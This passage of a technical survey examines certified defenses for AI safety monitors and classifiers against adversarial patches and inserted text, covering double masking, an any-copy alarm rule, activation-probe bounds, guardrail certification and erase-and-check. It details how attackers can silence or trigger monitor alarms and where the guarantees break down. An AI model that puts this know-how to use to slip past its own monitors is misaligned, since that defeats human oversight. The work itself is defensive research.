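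| Result on patched pictures | MRCert, 16 pixels | PatchCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels | PatchCURE, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 62.4 | 67.6 | 49.0 | 62.2 |
| Right label with a certificate | 44.2 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 0.0 |
| Right label with a certificate, where the patch fooled the classifier | 35.1 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 0.0 |

PatchCURE recovered the right label more often, but it could not certify any picture on which the patch had fooled the classifier. Its 12.8% in the second row comes from pictures on which the patch failed to do so. MRCert trades some right answers for the ability to identify about half of the rest as protected at 32 pixels.

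The attack targeted the classifier without its defense, so a better attack could lower MRCert's figures. The round-trip rate limits how far they can fall. MRCert gave both the right label and a round-trip certificate to 38.7% of clean ImageNet pictures for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. Crop voting with run-time certificates reached 30.5% and 12.1%. On ImageNette, which has only ten classes, MRCert's rates were 87.4% and 66.7%.

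### What the operator of a monitor can conclude

If a monitor does not flag an input and issues a run-time recovery certificate, it would not have flagged the clean original either, provided the attacker used at most one patch within the size limit. This guarantee applies to that particular input and does not depend on any test data.

An input can be unsafe even when the monitor's prediction for it is certified, because the proof only compares the monitor's predictions with one another. If the monitor misses an unsafe scene even without a patch, its failure to flag a patched version can still carry a valid certificate. Predictions on the masked copies can all agree and still be wrong. Of the clean ImageNet pictures that the standard detector accepted without a warning, nearly 9% were misclassified. An operator can estimate this error rate only from labeled examples.

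Certified accuracy, the unwavering share and the round-trip rate also describe a population of inputs, so they carry over to a running system only if its inputs, before any attack, resemble the test set. Huang and colleagues describe certified detection as a statistical guarantee for a data distribution. They also suggest using certified accuracy to judge how far to trust a prediction that raises no warning, but this can fail badly under attack.

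Certified accuracy limits the share of all inputs that can produce a wrong answer without a warning, but not the error rate among the answers the detector accepts. If a detector has a certified accuracy of 69.3% on 1,000 pictures, an attacker who patches all of them might force warnings on the 693 certified pictures and get wrong answers past the detector on the other 307. Only 30.7% of all inputs would then produce undetected errors, as guaranteed, but every accepted answer would be wrong.

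A missing certificate is equally hard to interpret, because it may mean that someone has attacked the input or only that the clean picture was difficult. If a picture has no round-trip certificate, a patch may be able to remove the picture's run-time certificate without changing the answer. An operator who sends every uncertified input to a person for review therefore gives attackers another way to cause interruptions. At MRCert's rate for 32-pixel patches, they could do this with up to 84% of inputs.

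## Can masking the input certify a monitor without changing the network?

A patch may affect every activation a monitor reads, but only through the input. A defender can therefore treat the network and the probe as one classifier that labels an image "alarm" or "silence", and mask parts of the image before it enters the network. The network needs no new architecture, and the probe can pool its features in any way. Xiang and colleagues' double-masking proof for PatchCleanser already covers such a classifier. But because a monitor has only two outputs, a defender who is mainly concerned about missed detections can use a simpler rule.

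### One flagged copy raises the alarm

The following rule and proof are an original derivation, not a published result, although several published defenses come close.

Let s be the monitor's score, and let H₁ to Hₖ be a covering mask set, which means that each allowed patch is hidden by at least one mask. The defender runs the network and the probe on all k masked copies of the picture and raises the alarm if s is above the threshold τ for at least one copy.

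Suppose every masked copy of an unsafe picture x scores above τ. The rule then raises the alarm on every patched version x′ too:

1. Some mask H in the set hides the patch completely.
2. Since x and x′ differ only under the patch, they become identical once H is in place.
3. The network computes the same activations for both masked pictures, so the probe gives both the same score, which is above τ. One such copy is enough for an alarm, whatever the attacker does to the others.

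The same argument gives a lower limit on the attacked score. For every x′ in A(x),

maxᵢ s(Hᵢ(x′)) ≥ minᵢ s(Hᵢ(x)).

Suppose there are four masks, τ = 1, and the masked copies of an unsafe picture score 2.1, 1.7, 2.4 and 1.3. If the patch lies under the fourth mask, the attacker may be able to lower the first three scores to any value, but the fourth stays at 1.3. No patch can bring the highest score below 1.3, so the monitor will always raise the alarm.

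One round of masks is enough because the defender decides in advance which answer to trust when the masked copies disagree. Double masking needs a second round to determine this. With 36 masks, the certificate requires 36 checks instead of 666.

The rule closely resembles the one-round detectors in the previous section. If an operator treats every warning from such a detector as an alarm, the detector becomes the same rule with the unmasked picture as an extra copy.

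The proof requires the two masked pictures to be exactly equal when they enter the network, so the defender must apply the mask before any step that mixes pixels, such as resizing or automatic brightness correction. If the network uses random numbers, the defender must hold them constant.

If no masked copy of a received picture scores above τ, an operator can also conclude that the clean picture was either safe or one of the unsafe pictures that have no certificate. The copy whose mask covers the patch matches a copy of the clean picture, so the clean picture had at least one unflagged copy.

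### The price in false alarms

Each extra copy adds another chance of a false alarm. If each masked copy of a safe picture has a 0.1% chance of scoring above τ, the chance that at least one of 36 does is at most 36 × 0.1% = 3.6%. This limit, called the union bound, holds however the errors are related. If the errors were independent, the rate would be 3.5%, and if they always fell on the same pictures, it would stay at 0.1%. The copies differ only in which 8% of the picture is missing, so their errors probably overlap a good deal.

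At the 1% false-alarm rate that McKenzie and colleagues used for their probes, the bound for 36 copies would be 36%, which is too high for most uses. Guaranteeing 1% overall this way requires a rate below 0.028% per copy, or about one false alarm in 3,600 safe pictures, which is hard even to measure.

It is easier to set the threshold on the highest of the 36 scores. Suppose the defender computes the highest masked score for each of 999 safe pictures and sorts these values. If τ is the 990th lowest, the highest masked score of a new safe picture from the same source has at most a 1% chance of exceeding τ. This procedure, called conformal calibration, accounts for any overlap between the errors and for errors that the masks cause. A monitor may be much more likely to flag a picture with a gray square than an ordinary one, so a false-alarm rate measured on unmasked pictures would not reliably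 predict the rate on masked ones.

Raising the threshold also reduces the number of unsafe pictures that can be certified. A safe picture causes a false alarm if any of its 36 scores is above the threshold, while an unsafe picture is certified only if all 36 of its scores are. Even a probe that separates safe from unsafe pictures well may leave a wide gap between the highest score of a safe picture and the lowest score of an unsafe one.

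### A patch can still set off the alarm

The rule gives no protection against a patch that causes a false alarm. The patch stays at least partly visible in most of the 36 copies, and the attacker needs only one copy to score above τ. This is probably easier than setting off a monitor that reads a single unmasked picture, because the attacker gets many slightly different attempts.

If the monitor instead raises the alarm only when every copy scores above τ, the guarantee covers false alarms rather than missed ones. A patch cannot cause a false alarm on a safe picture whose copies are all unflagged, because the copy that masks the patch stays unflagged. But an attacker can now prevent a real alarm by lowering one copy's score to τ or below.

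No rule based on a single round can prevent both errors, because the same first-round answers can come from a patched safe picture or a patched unsafe one, as in the earlier example of the dog and the cat. Double masking can distinguish these two cases.

| Rule | What the clean picture must satisfy | What no patch can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any copy is flagged | It is unsafe, and all 36 copies are flagged | Silence the alarm |
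| Alarm only if every copy is flagged | It is safe, and no copy is flagged | Set off the alarm |
| Double masking | The monitor is right under all 666 pairs of masks | Silence the alarm on an unsafe picture or set it off on a safe one |

### When a mask hides the evidence

A certificate for an unsafe picture requires the monitor to flag the picture under every mask. The monitor will fail to do so if the evidence is small enough for one mask to hide it.

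With the usual settings for a picture 224 pixels wide, the patch is 32 pixels wide and each mask is 64. At least one mask covers each possible patch position, so any object that fits in a 32-pixel square is completely hidden in at least one masked copy. Certification then fails unless the surroundings reveal the danger. A better proof could not help, because an attacker could cover the object with the patch.

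A mask may completely cover an object between 33 and 64 pixels wide, which is too large for a patch to cover. Smaller masks hide fewer of these objects, but the defender needs more of them. Masks 39 pixels wide, placed 8 pixels apart, require 625 masked copies of the input instead of 36. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, the union bound on false alarms rises from 3.6% to 62.5%.

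Xiang and colleagues found the same dependence on size in classifiers. PatchCleanser generally certified more ImageNet pictures when the main object was larger. Certified accuracy was 100% for some classes, including hamsters, and 4% for others, including screens. Size explains only part of this spread, since some classes are easy to confuse when a mask hides a distinctive detail.

The published method closest to the any-copy rule is *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), a defense for object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object they find. It is designed to stop patches from hiding objects from the detector. It runs the detector on many masked copies of the image and keeps objects found in any of them. Each mask covers everything on one side of a line, rather than a small square. Masking both sides of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, one side at a time,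 gives 120 copies.

The certificate requires only that, for each possible patch position, at least one of these masks hides the patch and leaves enough of the object for the detector to find. It cannot require the detector to find the object in every copy, because up to half of the masks hide a given object completely. The any-copy rule for monitors can use the same condition, since its proof needs only one flagged copy without the patch. With the standard set of 36 square masks, however, this condition is no weaker than requiring success on every copy, because each mask is the only one that hides certain patches.

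ObjectSeeker's results depended strongly on where the attacker could put the patch. The researchers tested square patches covering 1% of the picture on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. With the better of their two detectors, tuned to find 80% of objects without an attack, they certified 68.0% of objects against patches well away from the object, 55.2% against patches close to it, and 22.5% when the patch could overlap it. An attacker who can put the patch anywhere can overlap the object, so 22.5% is the relevant figure for a monitor without control over the scene. Even for this figure, an object counts as found if the detector's box covers only a small part of it.

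Keeping every box made the detector's output very imprecise, so ObjectSeeker needs an extra step to merge duplicates. In a monitor, repeated detections of one real danger would still produce one correct alarm, so this imprecision isn't evidence that a monitor would raise many false alarms. The certificate does not cover patches that make the detector report nonexistent objects.

### A separate certificate for each label

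A defender can protect against both errors by applying double masking to each yes-or-no question separately. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) did this for classifiers that list the objects in a picture. For MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the classifier answers 80 questions, such as whether there is a dog. Each answer is a yes or no, like a monitor's decision, but these classifiers do not use probes on another network's activations.

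The defense creates the masked copies once and reuses them for every label, because one run of the network produces predictions for all 80 labels. It then applies the double-masking procedure to each label's predictions separately, so a picture may be certified for "dog" but not for "bicycle".

Let T be the number of correct labels that the defense certifies as present, M the number of present labels without a certificate, and F the number of absent labels without one. Treating every uncertified answer as wrong gives

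certified recall = T/(T + M) and certified precision = T/(T + F).

Recall is the share of present objects that the system reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. No patch attack within the threat model can push either below its certified value.

Certified precision can be low even when nearly all absent labels are safe from attack. Suppose 100 pictures have 80 possible labels each, and of these 8,000 labels, 300 are present and 7,700 are absent. If the defense certifies half of the present labels and 98% of the absent ones, T is 150 and F, the number of absent labels left uncertified, is 154, so certified precision is about 49%. A monitor for rare dangers can have the same problem, because a small error rate on many safe inputs can produce more false alarms than true ones.

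The table gives average precision, which summarizes precision over a range of recall levels. The patch covers about 2% of the picture, and there are 36 masks.

| Average precision, in percent | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, no attack | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Defense, no attack | 85.3 | 92.6 |
| Certified, each label separately | 41.8 | 54.9 |
| Certified, using the patch's location | 44.9 | 56.0 |

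The last row relies on a single patch being in only one place. Suppose a patch in the lower left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, and only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels can be certified on its own, but no patch can hide all three, so at least one is sure to remain and certified recall for the picture is one third instead of zero. An operator with several monitors could use the same reasoning to prove that at least one of them raises the alarm.

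Jacob and colleagues attribute the gap between clean and certified performance to masks hiding objects, since many objects in MS-COCO are small. *WIP*, by Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, describes a 2024 predecessor of this defense that handled small objects poorly even without an attack. At a fixed threshold, double masking lowered recall on clean images from 79.2% to 61.8%, although it raised precision from 88.1% to 92.7%.

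The procedure explains much of this loss. Suppose a clean picture contains a toaster that only one mask hides. In the first round, 35 masked copies give "toaster" and one gives "no toaster". The second round takes the copy with the minority answer and adds each second mask in turn. The toaster stays hidden every time, so all the answers are "no toaster", and the defense returns that answer. In the tests, the area under the precision-recall curve for toasters was 0.333 without the defense and 0.158 with it, and the certified value was 0.013. For people, who are often larger, the three values were 0.961, 0.952 and 0.858.

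On the same picture, the any-copy rule does raise the alarm, because the monitor flags 35 copies, but the alarm has no certificate. For a monitor that looks for small dangers, double masking may therefore cause more missed detections in normal use than it prevents under attack. The any-copy rule avoids this but raises more false alarms.

### The network still acts on the unmasked input

A monitor that checks whether a scene is dangerous can reasonably read activations from masked copies of the image, because the danger exists whether or not there is a patch. But many feature-based monitors are meant to detect what the network is about to do. The network normally acts on the unmasked image, where its activations can differ from those on every masked copy.

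The certificate covers only scenes that are already unsafe without the attacker's patch, so it does not cover harmless scenes that the patch makes unsafe. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches that steer a robot model toward an action of the attacker's choice whenever they are in view. In a harmless scene, the mask that hides such a patch also removes the reason for an alarm, because the robot would behave normally without the patch. The monitor may flag another masked copy, but nothing guarantees that. Reading the unmasked activations as well might catch the attack, but there is no proof that it would.

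One solution is to have the system act on a masked copy of the input as well. In *CertVLA*, the robot makes the movement predicted under a single mask, provided that adding any second mask barely changes that prediction.

The proof is similar to the one for the any-copy rule. Some second mask hides the patch, so the prediction with both masks is the same as it would be without an attack. The chosen movement is close to that prediction, even if the first mask leaves the patch visible. Each movement changes what the cameras see next, so a certificate for a whole run requires every prediction in it to pass.

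### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

CertVLA uses data to set how closely two predicted movements must agree. For each pair of masks, the researchers recorded how much the second mask changed the predicted movement in runs without an attack. They took the 95th percentile as that pair's normal variation and divided later differences by it. They then scored a separate set of attack-free runs. Each run's score is the lowest threshold at which all its predictions would have passed. Conformal calibration turned these scores into a threshold τ. For n runs and a permitted failure rate α, τ is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in ascending order. The paper uses α = 0.5, so with 19 runs, for example, τ would be the tenth score, which is the median.

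This yields two guarantees of different kinds:

- The deterministic one concerns attacks. If a prediction passes, the movement is within the permitted distance of one that the model would have predicted without the patch. This holds for every patch within the size limit and does not depend on chance.
- The statistical one concerns clean runs. A new run passes with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 50%, provided that it comes from the same source as the calibration runs. It limits how often the system withholds a certificate when nobody is attacking.

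An attacker can invalidate the statistical guarantee by making new runs unlike the calibration runs, but the deterministic guarantee still holds. Its practical value depends on the calibration. A smaller α raises τ, so more runs pass, but the permitted distance grows and the certificate guarantees less. Even a small distance does not prove that the robot completes its task. *CertVLA* assumes that any run made up of movements within that distance succeeds, which the masking argument cannot establish.

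The any-copy rule for monitors combines the two kinds of guarantee more simply. Calibrating τ on safe pictures gives a statistical limit on false alarms, while the proof against missed detections stays deterministic. Raising τ reduces the number of unsafe pictures that can be certified, but the remaining certificates are just as strong.

The researchers tested CertVLA on four robot models in simulation, against patches and against adversarial textures on objects. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed its task, and the percentage in which it did so with every prediction certified.

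| Robot model | Patch: completed | Patch: completed and certified | Texture: completed | Texture: completed and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These certified rates count the runs that received a certificate under the particular attacks tested, and a different patch might prevent more runs from passing. They are therefore not the same as certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on accuracy under every possible patch. The rates are also surprisingly high. With τ near the median of the calibration scores, only about half of clean runs similar to the calibration runs should pass, yet 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's runs passed and succeeded under a patch attack. The test runs therefore probably differed from the calibration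 runs, in which case we can infer little about them from the 50% figure.

On a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, a printed patch cut successful pick-and-place trials from nine in ten to four in ten. With CertVLA, the robot succeeded in six of ten, and three of those runs were certified throughout. The improvement from four to six could easily be chance.

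## Can a guarantee be built on the activations themselves?

Masking the input requires running the network once per mask, or 36 times in the usual setting. Certification would take much less compute if the defender could run the network once and then reason only about the resulting features. To do this, the defender needs limits on how many features a patch can alter and how far those features can move the pooled score.

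### A bound for a probe that averages

The following bound is an original derivation, not a published result, though it takes only a few lines. Suppose a probe gives each of n tokens a score between −1 and 1, and the monitor raises the alarm if the mean score exceeds τ. If a patch contaminates k tokens, it can change each of their scores by at most 2, and the other scores stay the same. The mean therefore moves by at most

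2k/n.

An unsafe picture has a certificate if its mean is above τ + 2k/n, and a safe picture has one if its mean is at most τ − 2k/n. The inequality also lets the monitor issue a certificate at run time, when the picture it receives may already contain a patch. If the received picture's mean is above τ + 2k/n, the clean picture's mean was above τ.

The table applies the bound to the earlier example, where a vision transformer has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens and a 32-pixel patch overlaps up to three tiles per side. The number of tokens the patch affects depends on how far attention spreads the change before the probe reads them.

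| Where tokens exchange information | Contaminated tokens | Largest change in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9 | 0.09 |
| Within squares of 2 by 2 tokens | 16 | 0.16 |
| Within columns one token wide | 42 | 0.43 |
| Within columns two tokens wide | 56 | 0.57 |
| Across the whole picture | 196 | 2 |

In the last row, the bound equals the full range of the mean, so it guarantees nothing. An ordinary vision transformer falls in that row after one layer. The first row applies only to a probe that reads the tokens before any attention, when each token contains information from only one tile. The rows in between apply to models in which each token attends only to the others in a fixed group. If the groups are columns one token wide, for example, a patch that touches three columns can change all 14 tokens in each.

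The defender can often prove more by using the actual scores. Take τ = 0, columns one token wide, and an unsafe picture in which every score is 0.3. The simple bound fails because 0.3 is less than 0.43. But at worst, the attacker can push 42 scores down to −1, which lowers each by 1.3 and the mean by 0.28. The mean is then 0.02, still just above the threshold, so the picture can be certified. Three neighboring columns can lie in only twelve places, so the defender can easily check them all.

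To limit one token's influence, a monitor must bound each token's score before averaging. The robot monitor of Horiba and colleagues averages the activations first and then applies the sigmoid, so one extreme token can still push the output almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Clipping each token's score would add almost no overhead, but it would not certify this monitor, because the probe reads tokens after several layers of attention, which can spread a change in one token to others.

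As with the median, this robustness makes the monitor less sensitive. If a safe picture is certified against a patch of a given size, the monitor will also fail to flag a dangerous object of that size when one appears in the picture.

### Masking features instead of pixels

*PatchCURE* combines small receptive fields with double masking. It splits a network into two parts at a chosen layer. The first part has small receptive fields, so a patch contaminates only one block of the feature map. The second part can combine information from the whole image. The defense runs the first part once, applies double masking to the feature map, and runs only the second part on each masked copy.

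To certify a clean picture x, the defender computes its feature map f and works out the largest block of features that an allowed patch can contaminate, using the formula for contaminated features. Let B(f) be the set of all feature maps that differ from f within one such block, whatever values the block contains. The proof then has two steps:

1. For every patched picture x′ in A(x), the first part of the network produces a feature map in B(f). This holds because every feature outside the block has a receptive field that the patch does not touch.
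2. If the second part gives the correct label for f under every pair of feature masks, double masking returns the correct label for every feature map in B(f). This is the earlier theorem with features in place of pixels. It still holds because a mask that covers the block makes the clean and attacked feature maps identical.

Together, the steps show that no allowed patch can change the answer. B(f) also contains many feature maps that no real picture could produce, so the proof is stricter than necessary but still valid.

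When attention is confined to columns one token wide, the patch contaminates up to three adjacent columns out of 14. Twelve masks, each three columns wide, cover every case, which leaves 78 pairs to check. Local attention thus saves computation, but each mask hides 21% of the features, whereas a 64-pixel mask on the input hides 8% of the picture.

The kind of defense depends on where the model is split. Splitting at the input gives PatchCleanser. Splitting after the last attention layer leaves only a mean and a linear classifier in the second part, which is the form of a mean-pooled linear probe. The theorem therefore covers such a probe, provided that the layers before it have small receptive fields. The scores don't have to be limited, because the right mask removes all the contaminated ones.

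The any-copy rule from the previous section also applies here, by the same argument. The monitor raises the alarm if the mean of the unmasked scores exceeds τ under at least one feature mask. It computes each mean by subtracting the masked scores from the total, without running the network again.

Suppose τ = 1, and eight of the 14 columns in an unsafe picture have an average score of 3 while the rest have 0. The overall mean is 24/14, or about 1.7. The worst mask removes three of the eight columns and leaves a mean of 15/11, or about 1.4. That is still above τ, so no patch can stop the alarm, even one that lowers its three columns to −1,000. If instead three neighboring columns had a score of 8 each and the rest had 0, the overall mean would still be about 1.7, but one mask would remove all three and the picture would have no certificate.

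### What a monitor would need

A developer cannot simply switch an existing transformer to local attention and keep the probe, because the switch would change the activations that both the network and the probe learned to use. *PatchCURE* started from pretrained weights and fine-tuned the modified network to classify ImageNet pictures, hiding random parts of the feature map during training. For a monitor, the developer could either retrain the deployed model this way or give the monitor its own local network.

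Retraining the deployed model lets the probe read activations that the model actually uses. The masks apply only to the monitor's copy of the features, so the model can still use the unmasked features. But the probe must read a layer at or before the split, where features are still local and may contain little information about what the model will do. To read a later layer, the monitor would have to rerun the layers in between for every mask. It would then be reading activations that differ from those behind the model's actual output, as with masks on the input.

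A monitor can leave the deployed model unchanged by reading the features of a separate network, as the detector of Qi and colleagues does with CLIP. Such a monitor can detect whether a scene looks dangerous, but it has no access to the deployed model's internal state, so it could not detect, for example, that a robot model is about to make a harmful movement in a harmless scene.

As with masks on the input, neither design covers harmless scenes that the patch itself makes unsafe. Those would need certified detection.

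The receptive fields must also stay small through every layer before the probe. A class token or register shared by all groups would spread the patch's influence from one group to another, as would normalization over the whole image or groups that shift between layers. A single such step before the probe can raise the number of contaminated tokens from 42 to 196.

### Fewer false alarms near the training data

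Robustness proofs already exist for some monitors, but they don't cover patches. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) studies monitors that record the range of each neuron's values over the training data and warn when a later value falls outside it. On a laboratory race track, such monitors raised too many false alarms because small changes in lighting could push a neuron slightly out of its range.

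Cheng's remedy uses interval bounds, the method that Chiang and colleagues applied to patches. For each training picture, the defender calculates the range of values each monitored neuron could take if each pixel changed by up to Δ. The monitor records these ranges instead of single values. Suppose a neuron has the values 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 on three training pictures, so the ordinary monitor accepts anything from 1.0 to 2.0. If the calculated ranges are 0.8 to 1.3, 1.1 to 1.8 and 1.7 to 2.4, the new monitor accepts anything from 0.8 to 2.4. A monitor that records only whether a neuron is on or off accepts both states if the neuron's range crosses the switching point.

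The resulting guarantee rules out false alarms near the training data, because the monitor cannot warn about an input that differs from some training picture by at most Δ in every pixel. The defender can measure the difference in the features at a chosen layer instead of in pixels. On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detection rate for unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness or ice on the track, stayed roughly the same.

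But the method offers no guarantee against missed detections, and widening the ranges can only make the monitor warn less often. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely warned about anything. A defender could calculate the ranges for patches instead of small pixel changes, and the proof would still hold. But it would cover only patched versions of the training pictures, and the ranges would probably be so wide that the monitor would seldom raise an alarm.

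### Boxes around harmful activations

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to rule out missed detections in guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. They trained three classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier summarizes a text in the final activation vector of one token, then applies a linear layer and a sigmoid, which together have the same form as a linear probe.

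The researchers collected the activation vectors of 10,000 toxic texts and enclosed them in a box, which they rotated to fit the data closely. They then asked whether the classifier flags every point in the box. For a linear score this needs no search. If the coordinate hᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest score in the box is

Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If this score is above the threshold, so is every other score in the box.

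The probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, shows how such a test can fail. Three harmful examples at (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (1.5, 0) score 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The smallest axis-aligned box around them runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. The lowest score in the box is 0.5, at the corner (1, 1), where there is no example. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe flags all three examples, but the box cannot be certified because the score at that corner is below the threshold.

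Every box in the experiment contained a counterexample, with all three classifiers, at both thresholds, and with either one large box or several smaller ones. Loose corners were one cause. Another was that some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, and a box that contains a missed text can never pass. The result confirms that the classifiers miss some known toxic texts, which an ordinary test on those texts would also have found. It does not show whether the boxes would have passed without those texts.

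A certificate would also have left out most toxic texts for the Llama classifier, even though this classifier separated toxic from harmless texts best. The single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back, because the classifier's activations for toxic text were too scattered for one box to capture.

The researchers also fitted probability distributions to the toxic activations. At the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives, they estimated that the classifiers would flag 90% (GPT-2), 80% (Llama) and 55% (BERT) of activations drawn from these distributions. These estimates describe typical harmful text and do not limit an attacker, who can search for the atypical activations that the classifier misses.

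### Limits on how fast the output can change

Other guarantees limit how much the output can change when the input changes a little. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length d in its input changes its output by at most L·d, where length is the square root of the sum of squared changes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to detect small disturbances that flip a classifier's answer.

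Suppose "dog" leads every other class by q on a clean picture, and "cat" leads by q′ after an attack of length d. The difference between the dog and cat scores has then changed by at least q + q′, and it can change by at most √2·L·d, so q′ is at most √2·L·d − q. The defender does not know q, but q cannot be negative, so q′ is at most √2·L·d. A detector that rejects every input whose leading class is ahead by at most √2·L·ε therefore catches every successful attack of length up to ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, it rejects every input whose leading class is ahead by 0.42 or less.

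This rules out missed attacks but not false alarms, since clean pictures can also have small leads. On CIFAR-10, with a network designed to have L = 1, the certified detector rejected 10.5% of clean pictures at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.0.

Ordinary networks have no known constant small enough to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each input. On ImageNet, the better of their two detectors rejected at least 99% of successful attacks in the main tests, and the conditions for a formal certificate held for 63% to 80% of them. Those conditions depend on the clean picture, so an operator cannot check them for a new input. When the attack was designed to give the wrong class a large lead, the certified share fell to between 12% and 33%. A more cautious estimate raised the certified share to at least 92%, but also caused more false alarms.

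Earlier work certified the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. The usual monitor flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low, so an attacker tries to raise that confidence. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, calculated interval bounds on the confidence and trained the network to keep the upper bound low. For a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the classes in CIFAR-10, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could raise the confidence in any class above 22.7%. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and with ten classes, complete uncertainty means 10%.)

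Their guaranteed AUC measures how well the monitor separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones when every unfamiliar picture gets the highest confidence that the bound allows. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the guaranteed AUC was 98.1%, compared with 99.7% without an attack. The guarantee was much weaker when the two sets were more alike. The researchers' preferred version for CIFAR-10 separated it from CIFAR-100 with an AUC of 85.6% without an attack, but the guaranteed AUC was 42.3%, which is below chance. In both cases only the unfamiliar pictures could change, so the figures do not cover an attacker who causes false alarms by making familiar pictures look unfamiliar.

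Interval bounds become too loose in large networks. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) avoids them by averaging the classifier's confidence over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an input change of length d can raise the averaged confidence by at most about 0.8·d/σ. This works for any architecture, but the guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original. In practice it also holds only with high probability, because the defender must estimate the average from a sample of noisy copies.

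### From a region of activations to patched inputs

These guarantees differ in the error they exclude and in the changes they allow.

| Kind of monitor | Error excluded | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neuron ranges | False alarms | Each pixel or feature by up to Δ, starting from a training picture |
| Guardrail classifier with boxes | Missed detections | Any activation vector inside the box |
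| Lipschitz margin | Missed detections | All pixels together by a length of up to ε |
| Confidence with interval bounds | Missed detections | Each pixel by 0.01 to 0.3, depending on the dataset |
| Confidence with added noise | Missed detections | All pixels together, by a length that depends on the noise |

None of these guarantees covers a patch. Turning one pixel from black to white changes each of three color channels by 1, a change of length √3, or about 1.73. Zhang and colleagues count stickers on traffic signs among the threats that length can describe, but the largest ε they tested on color pictures was 1.0, so even a single-pixel sticker could fall outside the guarantee. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can have a length of 55. The bound would then allow the averaged confidence to rise by 44/σ, so σ would have to exceed 44 for the bound to rule anything out, even though pixel values only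 run from 0 to 1.

The boxes have a different problem, because they do not refer to inputs at all. Let h(x′) be the activation vector that the monitor reads when it receives x′. To certify an unsafe picture x through a region R of activation space, the defender has to prove two things:

1. h(x′) lies in R for every patched picture x′ in A(x).
2. The monitor raises the alarm at every point in R.

Kezins and colleagues test the second condition for boxes around known examples. Nothing guarantees the first, because an attacker may find an input whose activations lie outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. A counterexample inside the box may also be a point that no text can produce. Kezins and colleagues could not check this directly because they could not turn their counterexamples back into text. The attack on activations by Li, Yang and colleagues left the same question open.

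*PatchCURE* meets the first condition through its architecture. R is the set of feature maps that differ from the clean one only within a single block, and small receptive fields guarantee that every patched image produces a feature map in R. The 2k/n bound depends on the same guarantee.

Another approach is to calculate interval bounds for a patch, up to the layer that the probe reads. These bounds give a box that is certain to contain h(x′), and the formula for the lowest score in a box then completes the proof. The difficulty is again that the ranges become too wide to be informative after many attention layers, according to Kezins and colleagues.

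The two routes might work better together. In a network with small receptive fields, only the k contaminated tokens need calculated ranges. If these ranges were narrower than the full range from −1 to 1, the mean's largest possible shift would be less than 2k/n. The ranges would also widen less if only a few local layers came before the probe.

There appears to be no published certificate against patches for a probe on a network's activations. The closest precedents detect attacks on image classifiers. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang et al., 2021) extends PatchGuard by masking each block of the feature map that a patch could contaminate and raising an alert if the resulting predictions disagree. *PatchCURE* includes a variant with the same kind of alert. Both methods monitor features and have proofs against patches. But their alert means that hiding some features changes the predicted class, whereas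 a safety probe is meant to detect danger whether or not anyone has added a patch.

A similar gap exists in runtime assurance, where a monitor decides when to hand control from a learned controller to a simpler, trusted one. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) discusses earlier work that bounds the risk of failure using the monitor's measured error rates and delays. Those rates describe random errors, but an attacker who controls the monitor's inputs can make it fail exactly when it is needed. According to the paper, every known version of the guarantee assumes that the monitor's error is zero or random.

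## Does the same reasoning work for text inserted into a language model's input?

In text, the counterpart of a patch is a run of at most d added tokens. An attacker might append it to a harmful request, or insert it in the middle, to keep a monitor from flagging the request. Unlike a sticker, which hides part of a scene, added text leaves all the original tokens in their original order, so a defender who deletes the right run recovers the original prompt exactly. This makes it much easier to certify a monitor against missed detections, though not against false alarms.

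### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built the first certified defense of this kind. Their procedure, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter, which can be any classifier that labels a text harmful or safe. Against a suffix (text added at the end), it has three steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to the last d.
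3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts.

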